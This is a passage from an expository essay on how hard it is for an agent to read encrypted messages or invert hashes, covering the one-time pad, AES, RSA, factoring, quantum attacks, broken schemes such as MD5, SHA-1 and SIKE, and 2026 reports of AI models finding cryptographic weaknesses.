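The sender and intended reader of an encrypted message both know what it says, whereas nobody knows the string the preimage agent is looking for if it was chosen at random and destroyed after being hashed. Suppose an agent has intercepted one encrypted message (the ciphertext), and its only final goal is to learn the original text (the plaintext). How hard this is depends on the cipher (the method of encryption), and even more on whether the agent has the key.

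Cryptographers usually assume that the agent knows how the cipher works. Reyzin, in *Information-Theoretic Encryption*, traces this assumption to Kerckhoffs, who suggested in 1883 that people can hope to keep only the key secret.

### The one-time pad

In a one-time pad, the sender and recipient share a key, a random string of bits as long as the message, which they use only once. The sender flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The recipient uses the key to flip the same bits back.

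Suppose the message is a single bit, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of "yes". It intercepts a 1. Either the message was "yes" and the key bit was 0, which had a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, or the message was "no" and the key bit was 1, which had a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The probability of "yes" given the intercepted 1 is therefore 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15), which is still 70 per cent.

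The general proof is almost as short. Let M be a message of n bits, K the random key and C the ciphertext. Exactly one key turns a given message m into a given ciphertext c, and that key has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ whatever the message is. So for every m,

Pr[ C = c | M = m ] = 2⁻ⁿ.

Averaging over all the messages gives Pr[ C = c ] = 2⁻ⁿ as well. By Bayes's rule,

Pr[ M = m | C = c ] = Pr[ M = m ] × 2⁻ⁿ / 2⁻ⁿ = Pr[ M = m ].

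After seeing the ciphertext, the agent should believe exactly what it believed before about the message. This property is called perfect secrecy, and its theory goes back to Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). The ciphertext does reveal the message's length, so if the sender spelled out "yes" or "no" in letters, the agent could tell which was sent by counting the letters.

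The proof doesn't rely on a hardness assumption, so it applies even to an agent with unlimited computing power. If the agent tried every key, it would get every possible message of that length exactly once and couldn't tell which was right. An agent looking for a preimage, by contrast, can check a candidate with one hash. Intelligence can still help the agent guess better from other evidence. Somebody who had studied the sender carefully might start out 95 per cent sure that the message was "yes" instead of 70 per cent, but analysing the ciphertext wouldn't make them any surer.

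Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages. For a ciphertext to leave every message possible, each message needs a key that encrypts it to that ciphertext, and no two messages can share that key, because the recipient couldn't tell them apart. Stinson (1995) proves in his textbook *Cryptography* that when the numbers of messages, keys and ciphertexts are equal, secrecy is perfect only if every key is equally likely and exactly one key links each message to each ciphertext. Using a pad twice destroys perfect secrecy, because anyone who combines the two ciphertexts can cancel out the key. This leaves a mixture of the two messages, which is often enough to work out both.

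### AES-128

Most ciphers in everyday use have short keys. AES-128, a version of the US government's standard cipher, encrypts a message in 16-byte blocks, using a 128-bit (16-byte) key and ten rounds of the same basic operations. Since the key can encrypt a message much longer than itself, the secrecy can't be perfect.

A fairly short ciphertext almost certainly determines the message. An English letter takes up eight bits in a computer but carries only about 1.5 bits of information, because most strings of letters are nonsense. Each extra letter therefore makes a wrong key about 90 times less likely to produce sensible English. After about 20 letters, probably none of the 2¹²⁸ − 1 wrong keys will produce it. (Smart, in another textbook called *Cryptography*, calls wrong keys that still look right "spurious keys".) So an agent that has intercepted an encrypted paragraph has all the information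 it needs to read it, and lacks only the computing power to try the keys.

An agent that knows what one block of the message says, perhaps because the sender always starts with the same greeting, can find the key a little faster than by brute force. *Revisiting the Biclique Attack on the AES*, by de Carvalho and Kowada, describes an attack on the full cipher that takes work equivalent to 2^126.69 encryptions, about 40% of the 2^128 needed to try every key.

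Their attack sorts the keys into groups of 2¹⁶ related keys and reuses the parts of the calculation that don't change within a group. An AES-128 encryption involves 200 look-ups in a substitution table, and the attack repeats only 79 of them for each key. It still tests every key, much as Bitcoin miners who use AsicBoost still make every try but reuse some of the work between tries.

More data reduces the work a little. De Carvalho and Kowada get it down to 2^125.90, which is 4.3 times less than brute force, but the attacker needs the encryptions of 2⁸⁸ blocks of its choosing, which would take up about 5 × 10²⁷ bytes. Their lowest figure is 2^125.64, but it requires the encryption of every possible block under the same key, and an agent that had all of those could look up the message without the key.

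If the Bitcoin network could test AES-128 keys as fast as it computes hashes, it would need about 10 billion years to try every key. The attack that uses one known block would take it about 4 billion years. Because that attack is faster than brute force, AES-128 is broken by a strict definition, but the agent is hardly any closer to reading the message. Grover's algorithm would reduce the search to about 2⁶⁴ quantum steps.

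### RSA and its trapdoor

With AES and the one-time pad, the sender and the recipient need to share a secret key in advance. RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977, avoids this by using two keys. The recipient publishes one, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the other to decrypt it.

In a toy version, the recipient picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, somebody cubes it to get 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31, the ciphertext. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, which gives 27,512,614,111. This is 33 × 833,715,579 + 4, so the remainder is 4, the original message.

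To find the private exponent, the recipient subtracts one from each of the two primes and multiplies the results, which gives 2 × 10 = 20. They then look for a number whose product with the public exponent, 3, is one more than a multiple of 20. The number 7 works, because 3 × 7 = 21. Cubing a number and then taking the seventh power is the same as raising it to the 21st power. A theorem of Euler's guarantees that dividing the 21st power of a message by 33 leaves the message itself as the remainder. For example, 4⁵ is 1,024, or 33 × 31 + 1, so it leaves a remainder of 1. Since 4²⁰ is the fourth power of 4⁵, it also leaves 1, and multiplying by 4 once more shows that 4²¹ leaves 4.

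The primes are the trapdoor. Someone who knows them can work out the private exponent almost instantly, but without them, a person who has only 33 and the public exponent apparently has to factor 33 first. Finding the 20 some other way would be no easier than factoring, because anyone who has the 20 can quickly work out the primes. They add up to 33 − 20 + 1 = 14, and 3 and 11 are the only pair that adds up to 14 and multiplies to 33. However, nobody has proved that reading an RSA message is as hard as factoring, and Cook mentions in *New RSA number factored* that there may be a way to break RSA without factoring.

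In RSA-2048, the product of the primes has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. Decrypting a message with the private exponent takes around 3,000 multiplications of numbers that long, which an ordinary computer does in milliseconds. People usually encrypt the message itself with AES and use RSA to send the AES key, so an agent that breaks either cipher can read it.

### Factoring a 617-digit number

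Trial division could take about 2¹⁰²⁴ steps to factor an RSA-2048 number. Better methods look for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number. For example, 7² and 4² both leave a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, so 33 divides 7² − 4², which is (7 − 4) × (7 + 4), or 3 × 11.

For larger numbers, such pairs are hard to find directly, so sieving methods build them by multiplying squares together. To factor 1,649, a sieve can use 41², which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 1,649, and 43², which leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². The product 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. This means 1,649 divides (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. The first number shares the factor 17 with 1,649 and the second shares 97, which gives 1,649 = 17 × 97.

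The number field sieve is the fastest known method for factoring large RSA numbers on ordinary computers. It also finishes with two squares, but it works in a more complicated number system, where the numbers it breaks into small primes are smaller. *Factoring RSA-240 and computing discrete logarithms in a 240-digit prime field* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2021) presents it after the quadratic sieve, an older, related method.

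In September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, used it to factor RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, he collected about 8.3 billion distinct relations, which are useful pieces like the two squares above. He then solved a system of equations with about 656 million rows to find a combination that worked. The whole calculation took the equivalent of 4,900 days on one graphics chip and would have cost about $414,000. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer factored a 270-digit number later that month with help from the company's Claude model. Neither engineer used a new algorithm.

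Cook estimates that factoring RSA-2048 would take about 10¹⁰ times as much work as factoring RSA-260. At Lu's prices, the work would cost about $4 quadrillion, or more than 30 years of the world's economic output. A million of his chips would take about 130,000 years.

Cook estimates that breaking RSA-2048 takes about 2¹⁰⁷ operations. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, from Tom's Hardware, gives 2¹¹², which is still 2⁹¹² times fewer than trial division needs. Doubling the key to 4,096 bits would square the work of trial division but only raise the best method's work from 2¹¹² to 2¹⁴⁴ operations.

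So an agent can beat brute force on RSA-2048 by a factor with 275 digits and still fail to read the message. Stinson calls a cipher computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least a specified, very large number of operations. A cipher can meet this standard despite enormous shortcuts if its keys are long enough to allow for them. This is why RSA needs 2,048-bit keys while AES needs only 128-bit keys, and even at those lengths RSA takes less work to break.

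The estimates could change suddenly, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had cracked RSA-2048. No company had claimed this, according to Reuters' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026), and cybersecurity experts were sceptical. Anthropic then announced a theoretical attack on lattice-based ciphers, a different family from RSA. Researchers said the attack didn't threaten RSA, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

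BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traces the rumour partly to six AI-generated papers from Google Research. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, said those papers proved the running time of the number field sieve without unproven assumptions. If the proofs are correct, factoring is no harder than people thought, but it could still be much easier.

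### Shor's algorithm

A large quantum computer could factor RSA-2048 numbers by finding the two squares in another way. Shor's algorithm picks a number and works out how often the remainders of its powers repeat when divided by the number to be factored. For example, the powers of 10 divided by 33 leave remainders of 10, 1, 10, 1 and so on, which repeat every two steps. So 10² leaves the same remainder as 1², and 33 divides (10 − 1) × (10 + 1), or 9 × 11. The 9 shares the factor 3 with 33, and 11 is the other prime factor.

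For a 617-digit number, the remainders might not repeat until the exponent has hundreds of digits. No known method for ordinary computers can find the length of such a cycle in a realistic time. A quantum computer can calculate the remainders for a superposition of exponents, then make the amplitudes interfere so that a measurement is likely to reveal the cycle's length.

Craig Gidney of Google estimates in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 1,399 error-corrected quantum bits and 6.5 billion of the most resource-intensive kind of operation. A 4,096-bit number would take 40 billion of these operations, so doubling the length of an RSA key makes Shor's algorithm only about six times as much work. Doubling the length of a digest, by contrast, cancels the advantage of Grover's algorithm.

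Error correction requires many more physical quantum bits, or qubits. Gidney thinks a machine with fewer than a million qubits could finish in less than a week. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* gives earlier estimates of a billion qubits in 2012 and 20 million in 2019. ScienceAlert's *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer* describes a more recent design, by a team led by the company Alice & Bob, that would need 22,593 qubits of a special type and 3.14 days, though other researchers had not yet reviewed it. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) proposes an even smaller machine, which would take longer. According to the same paper, the most advanced quantum processors of the time had at most a few hundred physical qubits.

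| | One-time pad | AES-128 | RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ciphertext settle the message? | No | Yes, after about 20 letters | Yes |
| Brute force | Useless | 2¹²⁸ keys | About 2¹⁰²⁴ trial divisions |
| Best published attack | None is possible | 2^126.69 with one known block | About 2¹⁰⁷ to 2¹¹² |
| With a large quantum computer | No change | About 2⁶⁴ steps | Perhaps a few days |
| What the secrecy relies on | A random key, used once | No big shortcut in AES | No fast way to factor or to avoid factoring |

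### What the key gives an agent

If two equally intelligent agents have the same computers but only one has the private key for an RSA-2048 message, that agent can read the message in milliseconds and the other will probably never read it. Reading the message is hard for every mind without the key, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is hard for every mind.

This matters for the parity claim, which compares a paid agent with one that wants the goal for its own sake. If only the paid agent has the key, it will do far better, but it would still do better if the two agents swapped motives. The advantage comes from the key, so the two agents must have the same information as well as the same computers and materials.

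The information also has to include the results of calculations that the agents can't do themselves. A number has only one set of prime factors, so an agent that knows an RSA public key already has, in Shannon's sense, all the information in the private key. The owner's only advantage is knowing the answer to a factoring problem, which they didn't have to solve because they chose the primes first and then multiplied them. One of the two primes is enough to reconstruct the rest of the private key, and it takes up 128 bytes. In that respect it resembles the preimage that Armstrong's all-powerful designer could write into an agent's memory.

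The key to a one-time pad is information in the ordinary sense, because no amount of thinking about the ciphertext can replace it. The agent would need a thousand pages of key to read a thousand-page message. With RSA and AES, enough computing power could replace the key, though nobody has nearly enough.

A specialist with one of the primes built in will beat a general planner that receives only the ciphertext and the public key. This result doesn't measure planning ability, because the specialist has information the planner lacks. A fair test of the single-planner claim would give the planner the prime too.

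Agents that start with equal information may not stay equally informed, because other people can respond to their motives. A bank might give its key to a contractor that it pays to recover old files, but refuse it to somebody who simply wanted to read them. An agent that wanted to read the files could apply for the contract, but it would get neither the job nor the key if the bank could see its motives. Wanting the message for its own sake is a real disadvantage here, but the disadvantage comes from the bank's policy, not from any difficulty in thinking about how to reach the goal. If an archive trusted enthusiasts more than contractors, the same motive would be an advantage.

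### Learning the message without breaking the cipher

An agent can learn the contents of an encrypted message without inverting any function, because this is a goal about the world, whereas inverting RSA is a mathematical goal. The recipient might tell it the contents or sell it the key, or somebody may have left an unencrypted copy somewhere. If the message gives a ship's departure time, the agent can wait at the harbour and see when the ship leaves. Even the security proof for the one-time pad doesn't rule out any of this, because it covers only what the agent can learn from the ciphertext.

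These routes will usually be far cheaper than factoring, so a competent agent would look into the people involved first. If factoring an RSA-2048 number costs $4 quadrillion and the recipient would sell the message for $10 million, factoring costs 400 million times as much as buying the message.

Mistakes in how people use a cipher can also let an agent read a message without the key, though they don't make factoring any easier. In the toy version of RSA, suppose the sender encrypts the number 3. Its cube is 27, which is less than 33, so the ciphertext is 27. Anybody can take the cube root and read the message without knowing the primes. The same thing happens with a 2,048-bit key and an exponent of 3 if the sender encrypts a message of 85 bytes or less without padding. An agent that expects either "yes" or "no" can also encrypt both with the public key and see which one matches the ciphertext.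 Properly designed systems prevent both problems by padding each message with random bits before encrypting it.

An agent can use a device that holds the private key to decrypt messages, even if the device never reveals the key. In 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego and Inria Nancy described an attack that starts with a huge number of queries to a device that applies the private key to any number it receives. While the agent has access to the device, it could submit a ciphertext and get the decrypted message. The attack lets it keep decrypting messages after that access ends.

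Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that the researchers carried out the attack on a 1,024-bit key with about 1,380 years of computation on a single processor core, while factoring the key would take 500,000 to a million years. Tom's Hardware puts the work for RSA-2048 at 2⁹⁰ operations instead of 2¹¹², about four million times less. The attack never recovers the private key. The most common forms of padding for RSA signatures stop devices from answering the queries the attack needs. Other experts had not yet reviewed the paper.

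People also sometimes learn a hashed text without inverting the hash function. In November 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted a digest of the title of Anthropic's unpublished lattice paper to show that he had seen the result. He used SHA-3, a newer standard hash function than SHA-256. Less than an hour later, somebody else posted a title with the same digest, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026). That person may have guessed the title or obtained it from somebody, but almost certainly hadn't found a way to invert SHA-3.

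A hardness assumption limits what an agent can compute from a ciphertext or a digest. It limits what the agent can achieve only if there is no easier way to get the same result. If the sender and recipient of an RSA message have died, and the key and every copy of the text are gone, the agent is left with the factoring problem. If somebody hashed a random string and destroyed it, there was never an easier way to recover the string, because the agent has nobody to ask and no copy to steal.

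## Hash functions and ciphers that were broken

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so the belief that no agent could find a SHA-256 preimage rests largely on the failure of everyone who has tried. Cryptographers have trusted other functions on similar evidence and were wrong about several of them.

### MD5 and SHA-1

Ron Rivest designed the hash function MD5 in 1991. Its digests have 128 bits, so a collision should take about 2⁶⁴ tries and a preimage about 2¹²⁸. In 1993 Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found a flaw in its core routine. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in that routine, but only from a starting value that MD5 doesn't use. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented collisions for the full function, found in about an hour on a large IBM computer. By 2013 Tao Xie, Fanbao Liu and Dengguo Feng had cut the work to about 2¹⁸ steps, which takes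 an ordinary computer less than a second.

SHA-1, which NIST published in 1995, lasted a little longer. In 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that would take 2⁶⁹ tries instead of 2⁸⁰. Nobody produced a collision until 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI made two different PDF files with the same digest. This took about 2^63.1 hash computations, equivalent to 6,500 years on one processor core plus 110 years on one graphics chip. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin reduced the work to 2^61.2 computations and estimated that renting the graphics chips would cost about $11,000.

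MD5 mixes a message into a running result in 64 small steps, and SHA-1 does so in 80. The attackers looked for a small difference between two messages that would spread through the running result in a predictable way and then cancel out. This requires certain bits to have certain values at each step. The attacker can arrange this for roughly the first 16 steps by choosing the 16 words of the message. After that, the function reuses those words, so the remaining conditions have to hold by luck. Each condition that holds half the time doubles the expected number of attempts.

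MD5 and SHA-1 were too easy to attack because of how they process the message. MD5 uses each message word four times, in different orders, without mixing the words together. SHA-1 expands the 16 words to 80, but only by combining and rotating bits, so an attacker can calculate exactly how any difference will spread through all 80. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) attributes the SHA-1 collisions to differences that survive with exceptionally high probability.

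None of this helps much in finding preimages, because knowing that a difference cancels out doesn't help anyone predict the digest.

| | Generic cost | Published attack on the full function |
|---|---|---|
| MD5 collision | 2⁶⁴ | 2¹⁸ (2013) |
| MD5 preimage | 2¹²⁸ | 2^123.4 (2009) |
| SHA-1 collision | 2⁸⁰ | 2^61.2 (2020) |
| SHA-1 preimage | 2¹⁶⁰ | None known |

Yu Sasaki and Kazumaro Aoki devised the MD5 preimage attack, which takes about 24 times fewer computations than brute force and needs around 1.5 petabytes of memory. If the Bitcoin network could carry out those computations as fast as it hashes, the attack would take about 430 million years, compared with 10 billion for brute force. So an agent that wanted an all-zero MD5 digest would still have no realistic hope of getting one, although MD5 is the standard example of a broken hash function. In 2015, Thomas Espitau, Pierre-Alain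 Fouque and Pierre Karpman extended preimage attacks on SHA-1 to 62 of its 80 steps.

Preimage resistance doesn't always hold up this well. In 2008, Leurent showed how to find preimages for MD4, MD5's predecessor, in about 2¹⁰² steps instead of 2¹²⁸, or about 67 million times fewer. Preimage resistance can also fail when collision resistance doesn't. Aumasson's example is VSH, a hash function built on RSA-like arithmetic that came with a proof of collision resistance but turned out not to resist preimage attacks.

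### SIKE

MD5 and SHA-1 weakened over years, with plenty of warning, but SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, failed suddenly. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the underlying scheme in 2011, and in July 2022 NIST kept SIKE as a candidate in its search for encryption that could withstand quantum computers.

SIKE's security depended on a network of elliptic curves, which are curves whose points can be added together. Each link in the network is an isogeny, a map from one curve to another that preserves this addition. A user's secret is a path through the network, and the public key includes the curve at the end. In SIKEp434, the smallest version proposed for real use, one side's path has 137 steps with about three choices at each, which gives roughly 2²¹⁷ possible paths. Searching from both ends at once reduces the search to about 2¹⁰⁹.

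The public key also has to include where the path sends certain points, so that the two sides can arrive at the same secret. Christophe Petit used this extra information in 2017 to attack some variants of the scheme, but his method didn't work on SIKE itself.

On 30 July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack on SIKE that used the extra points in its public keys to find the secret path. They relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 about gluing two elliptic curves together to make a two-dimensional surface. The attacker guesses a short piece of the path and uses the extra points to build a map from the glued surface to another surface. That second surface splits into two curves again if the guess is right, but almost never does otherwise. The attacker can therefore check the path piece by piece, which takes hundreds of tests instead of 2¹⁰⁹.

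Castryck and Decru's program recovered a SIKEp434 key in about 62 minutes on one processor core, and a key for the largest version of SIKE in about 21 hours. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* similarly describes the break as taking an hour on a laptop. Damien Robert soon showed that attacks of this kind run in polynomial time, so the problem that everyone had presumed exponential had never been hard. Entrust's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) presents SIKE as an example of evaluation working as intended, since NIST hadn't yet adopted it. That is fair to NIST, but SIKE had survived 11 years of public study even though the theorem used to break it was 14 years older than the scheme, and few people knew both subjects well enough to connect them.

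The attack needs the extra points. Finding a path between two curves without them still appears to be hard.

### Shortened versions of SHA-256 and SHA-512

SHA-256 has 64 steps and SHA-512 has 80. Both expand the message in a more complicated way than SHA-1 does, which makes differences between messages much harder to trace through the steps. Cryptanalysts therefore attack versions with fewer steps. The table shows their progress in work published by the end of 2024.

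| | Collision | Preimage |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 (64 steps) | 31 steps, with an actual collision | 45 steps, at a cost of 2^255.5 |
| SHA-512 (80 steps) | 31 steps, at a cost of 2^115.6 | 50 steps, at a cost of 2^511.5 |

Yingxin Li, Fukang Liu, Gaoli Wang and colleagues published the collision results in 2024. Dmitry Khovratovich, Christian Rechberger and Alexandra Savelieva published the preimage attacks in 2012. The preimage attacks cover more steps but hardly count as progress towards finding a preimage, because at 45 steps the attack takes only 29 per cent less work than brute force.

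By 2013, researchers had found actual collisions for versions of SHA-256 with up to 28 of its 64 steps, and by 2024 they had reached 31. At that rate, they would reach all 64 in about 120 years. SIKE is a good reason not to rely on such a forecast, since nobody could have predicted its failure from the earlier attacks on it.

### What AI systems have done

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly shown an AI system breaking a full-strength standard hash function or cipher. AI systems had broken several schemes that never became standards, improved attacks on weakened versions of standard ciphers, and found many programming errors.

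Machine learning was first used in codebreaking as a component of attacks that people designed. In 2019 Aron Gohr applied it to Speck32/64, a small cipher with 22 rounds. He encrypted pairs of inputs that differed in a fixed way, trained neural networks to tell the resulting pairs from random ones, and used the networks to rank guesses at the key. His attack on 11 of the 22 rounds took work equivalent to about 2³⁸ encryptions, compared with 2⁴⁶ for the best earlier attack.

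By 2026, language models were devising attacks themselves. In July Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK relies on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and an attacker has to find a hidden transformation between two of them. As The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) explains, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a suitable symmetry of the lattice would roughly halve the dimension of the problem, but they hadn't shown how to use this against HAWK. Claude found the symmetry in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, and the person supervising it wasn't a specialist in lattices.

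For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers provided as a challenge, the work fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, which takes less than four hours on a 96-core server. For the versions meant for real use, the estimates fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², still too high for anyone to forge signatures in practice. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of HAWK's advantage over its rivals. The designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026). As with SIKE, the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), thinks that thorough use of known tools is exactly what AI systems are good at.

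MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported in November 2026 that an internal model had found collisions for Waterfall-256 and Blender-256, two full-strength hash functions submitted to the SHA-3 competition. The collisions took 0.045 seconds for Waterfall and at most 2.3 seconds for Blender. If these claims are right, they are the closest an AI system has come to breaking something like SHA-256. But neither function became a standard, and experts had put far less work into attacking them than into attacking SHA-256.

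The results on standard ciphers apply only to weakened versions. Claude improved an attack on AES-128 reduced to seven of its ten rounds. The attack compares calculations with a very large stored table, and earlier versions had to repeat one stage for each of 256 possible guesses. Claude found a way to compute a fingerprint that is the same for all 256. Anthropic estimates that this makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster. It would still take about 2⁸⁹ operations, and the attacker would first need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs, so nobody can run it. Two researchers spent nearly a month checking that the attack was correct.

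Anthropic is more confident about an attack on LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for small devices, because the attack runs. It recovers a key for 13 of LEA's 24 rounds in under an hour on a desktop computer. The company also reports a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent, and improvements of less than tenfold to existing attacks on SHA-1.

Some attacks exploit mistakes in a program rather than flaws in its design. In the official code for DRS, a rejected signature scheme, MiniMax's model found one "&" where the program needed two. This let it skip the checks and forge signatures in less than a second. Correcting the typo fixes the problem, whereas careful programming could not have made SIKE secure. The two kinds of attack are easy to confuse in some of MiniMax's other results. Earlier AI attacks on Blender-256 had used only bugs in the code, but MiniMax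 says its model also broke the underlying design.

### A theoretical attack on the lattice standards

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice-based ciphers that needs a quantum computer. It targets a type of problem that underlies two current NIST standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers who saw the results before publication, assessed the attack in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack takes quasi-polynomial time, roughly n to the power log n steps, if the size of some other parts of the problem stays fixed. Even against the weakest versions of the standards, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which makes it much slower than previously known attacks that are themselves impractical.

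The panel describes the advance as asymptotic. If designers strengthened the standards by increasing n, security would grow much more slowly than they expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. A result can therefore change what cryptographers believe about a family of problems without making any existing key easier to find.

The theory behind the attack still came as a surprise, one independent researcher told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). The attack exploits the regular structure that makes these lattices efficient. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) had quoted a statement from the security analysis of Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM, that the best known attacks did not use this structure. This was true of the attacks people had found, but it gave much weaker support to the idea that the structure was harmless.

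The panel thinks somebody will probably improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. Anthropic's proofs have passed a computer check in the proof language Lean. But according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), human mathematicians hadn't yet checked the proofs independently, and only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers.

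### How strong the evidence from failed attacks is

Failed attempts to break a hash function are evidence against the flaws that the attackers could have found. Suppose you initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that a hash function has a serious flaw, and that 25 years of research would have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. If nobody finds one, the probability of a flaw falls to about 2 per cent by Bayes's rule. But if the flaw would be so subtle that researchers had only a 5 per cent chance of finding it, the probability falls only to about 19 per cent.

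The numbers are invented, but they show why humans' failure to do something is weak evidence that no intelligence can do it. A superintelligent agent would look for flaws that humans are unlikely to notice. A proof would rule out those flaws too, because it would apply to every possible algorithm.

The evidence is better where there is also some reason to expect no flaw. SIKE, HAWK and the lattice standards all rely on tidy mathematical objects, and the attackers exploited their structure. Green points out that public-key encryption needs such objects because it needs a trapdoor, and that people have found only a handful that work. He doubts that enough researchers have studied even RSA to rule out good attacks. Hash functions and ciphers like AES need no trapdoor, so their designers can make them as messy as possible.

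Aumasson, who has designed hash functions, is confident that language models won't break any established scheme. A modern hash function is essentially a long series of simple operations chosen to interfere with one another, and he sees no higher-level pattern for an attacker to reason about. He also argues that AI systems are unlikely to find a new kind of attack, because nearly all attacks on such functions track differences between inputs and researchers have explored this approach thoroughly. The first argument is a good reason to trust SHA-256, but the second rests mostly on the failure of past attempts, and researchers can't explore a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. Green is more cautious. He thinks AI systems might eventually make progress with entirely new techniques, though he hasn't seen them show the insight that would take.

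Attackers may also give up because others have failed. When Anthropic first set Claude to work on AES, Claude concluded that there was nothing easy to find in the most heavily studied cipher. It improved the seven-round attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking for new ideas. If people behave similarly, a famous cipher has survived for so long partly because few of them seriously expected to break it.

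Aumasson notes that most failed attacks go unpublished, so researchers have put more effort into these functions than the literature shows. CIRG therefore wants AI companies to disclose which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies tried to break them. Aumasson thinks Claude's failure to find anything against full AES may matter more than the attack it did find.

Successful attacks can also stay secret. In 1974 the IBM team that designed DES knew how to attack ciphers by tracking differences, 16 years before academics published the method. In 2012 investigators found that the spyware Flame had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft certificate, and Marc Stevens worked out that its makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency called for an immediate upgrade of government encryption after private warnings from AI companies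 (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency and two other government bodies said recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. The next day, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards but called for an urgent re-evaluation of the field's projections.

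Theorists' most general assumptions may be no safer. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Hundreds of papers assume it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI model had proved it false and that a Lean check had confirmed the proof. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that independent experts, including two of the people who formulated the hypothesis, had agreed to examine the work but hadn't yet validated it. The claimed algorithm is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, so it leaves P versus NP open. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* reports OpenAI's caution that practical improvements will take much more research. If the proof is right, most experts drew the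 wrong conclusion from decades of failure to find such an algorithm.

Proofs of security don't remove the problem, because they usually rely on a hardness assumption. They can also be wrong. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the developers of CryptanalysisBench, a test of AI systems' code-breaking ability, who say that models found an error in the published proof for an encryption scheme called KINDI. When Aumasson asked language models to check proofs from a leading 2026 cryptography conference, the models found problems in most of them, though a faulty proof can still have a true conclusion.

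### What changes when somebody finds an attack

In 2003 the only known way to make two files with the same MD5 digest was a search of about 2⁶⁴ tries. Ten years later anybody could do it with a laptop and a downloaded program. Finding the method took exceptionally able people years of work, but using it takes almost no ability. Similarly, Anthropic spent $100,000 finding the HAWK attack and then published code that recovers HAWK-256 keys. These programs work regardless of why somebody wants a collision or a key.

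An attack makes a goal tractable only if it takes little enough computation to run. MD5's preimage resistance has been broken since 2009 in the same strict sense as AES-128, but the attack reduces the work only by a factor of 24, and nobody can find a preimage that way. The Bitcoin network could find one SHA-256 preimage in a year only if an attack reduced the work by a factor of about 2¹⁶¹, so a saving as small as MD5's would not make the goal tractable.

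Somebody who found such a method and kept it secret would have an enormous advantage, much like the owner of an RSA private key. But other agents could discover the method by studying the published function, without any secret information from its designers.

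## Levin's universal search and whether one-way functions exist

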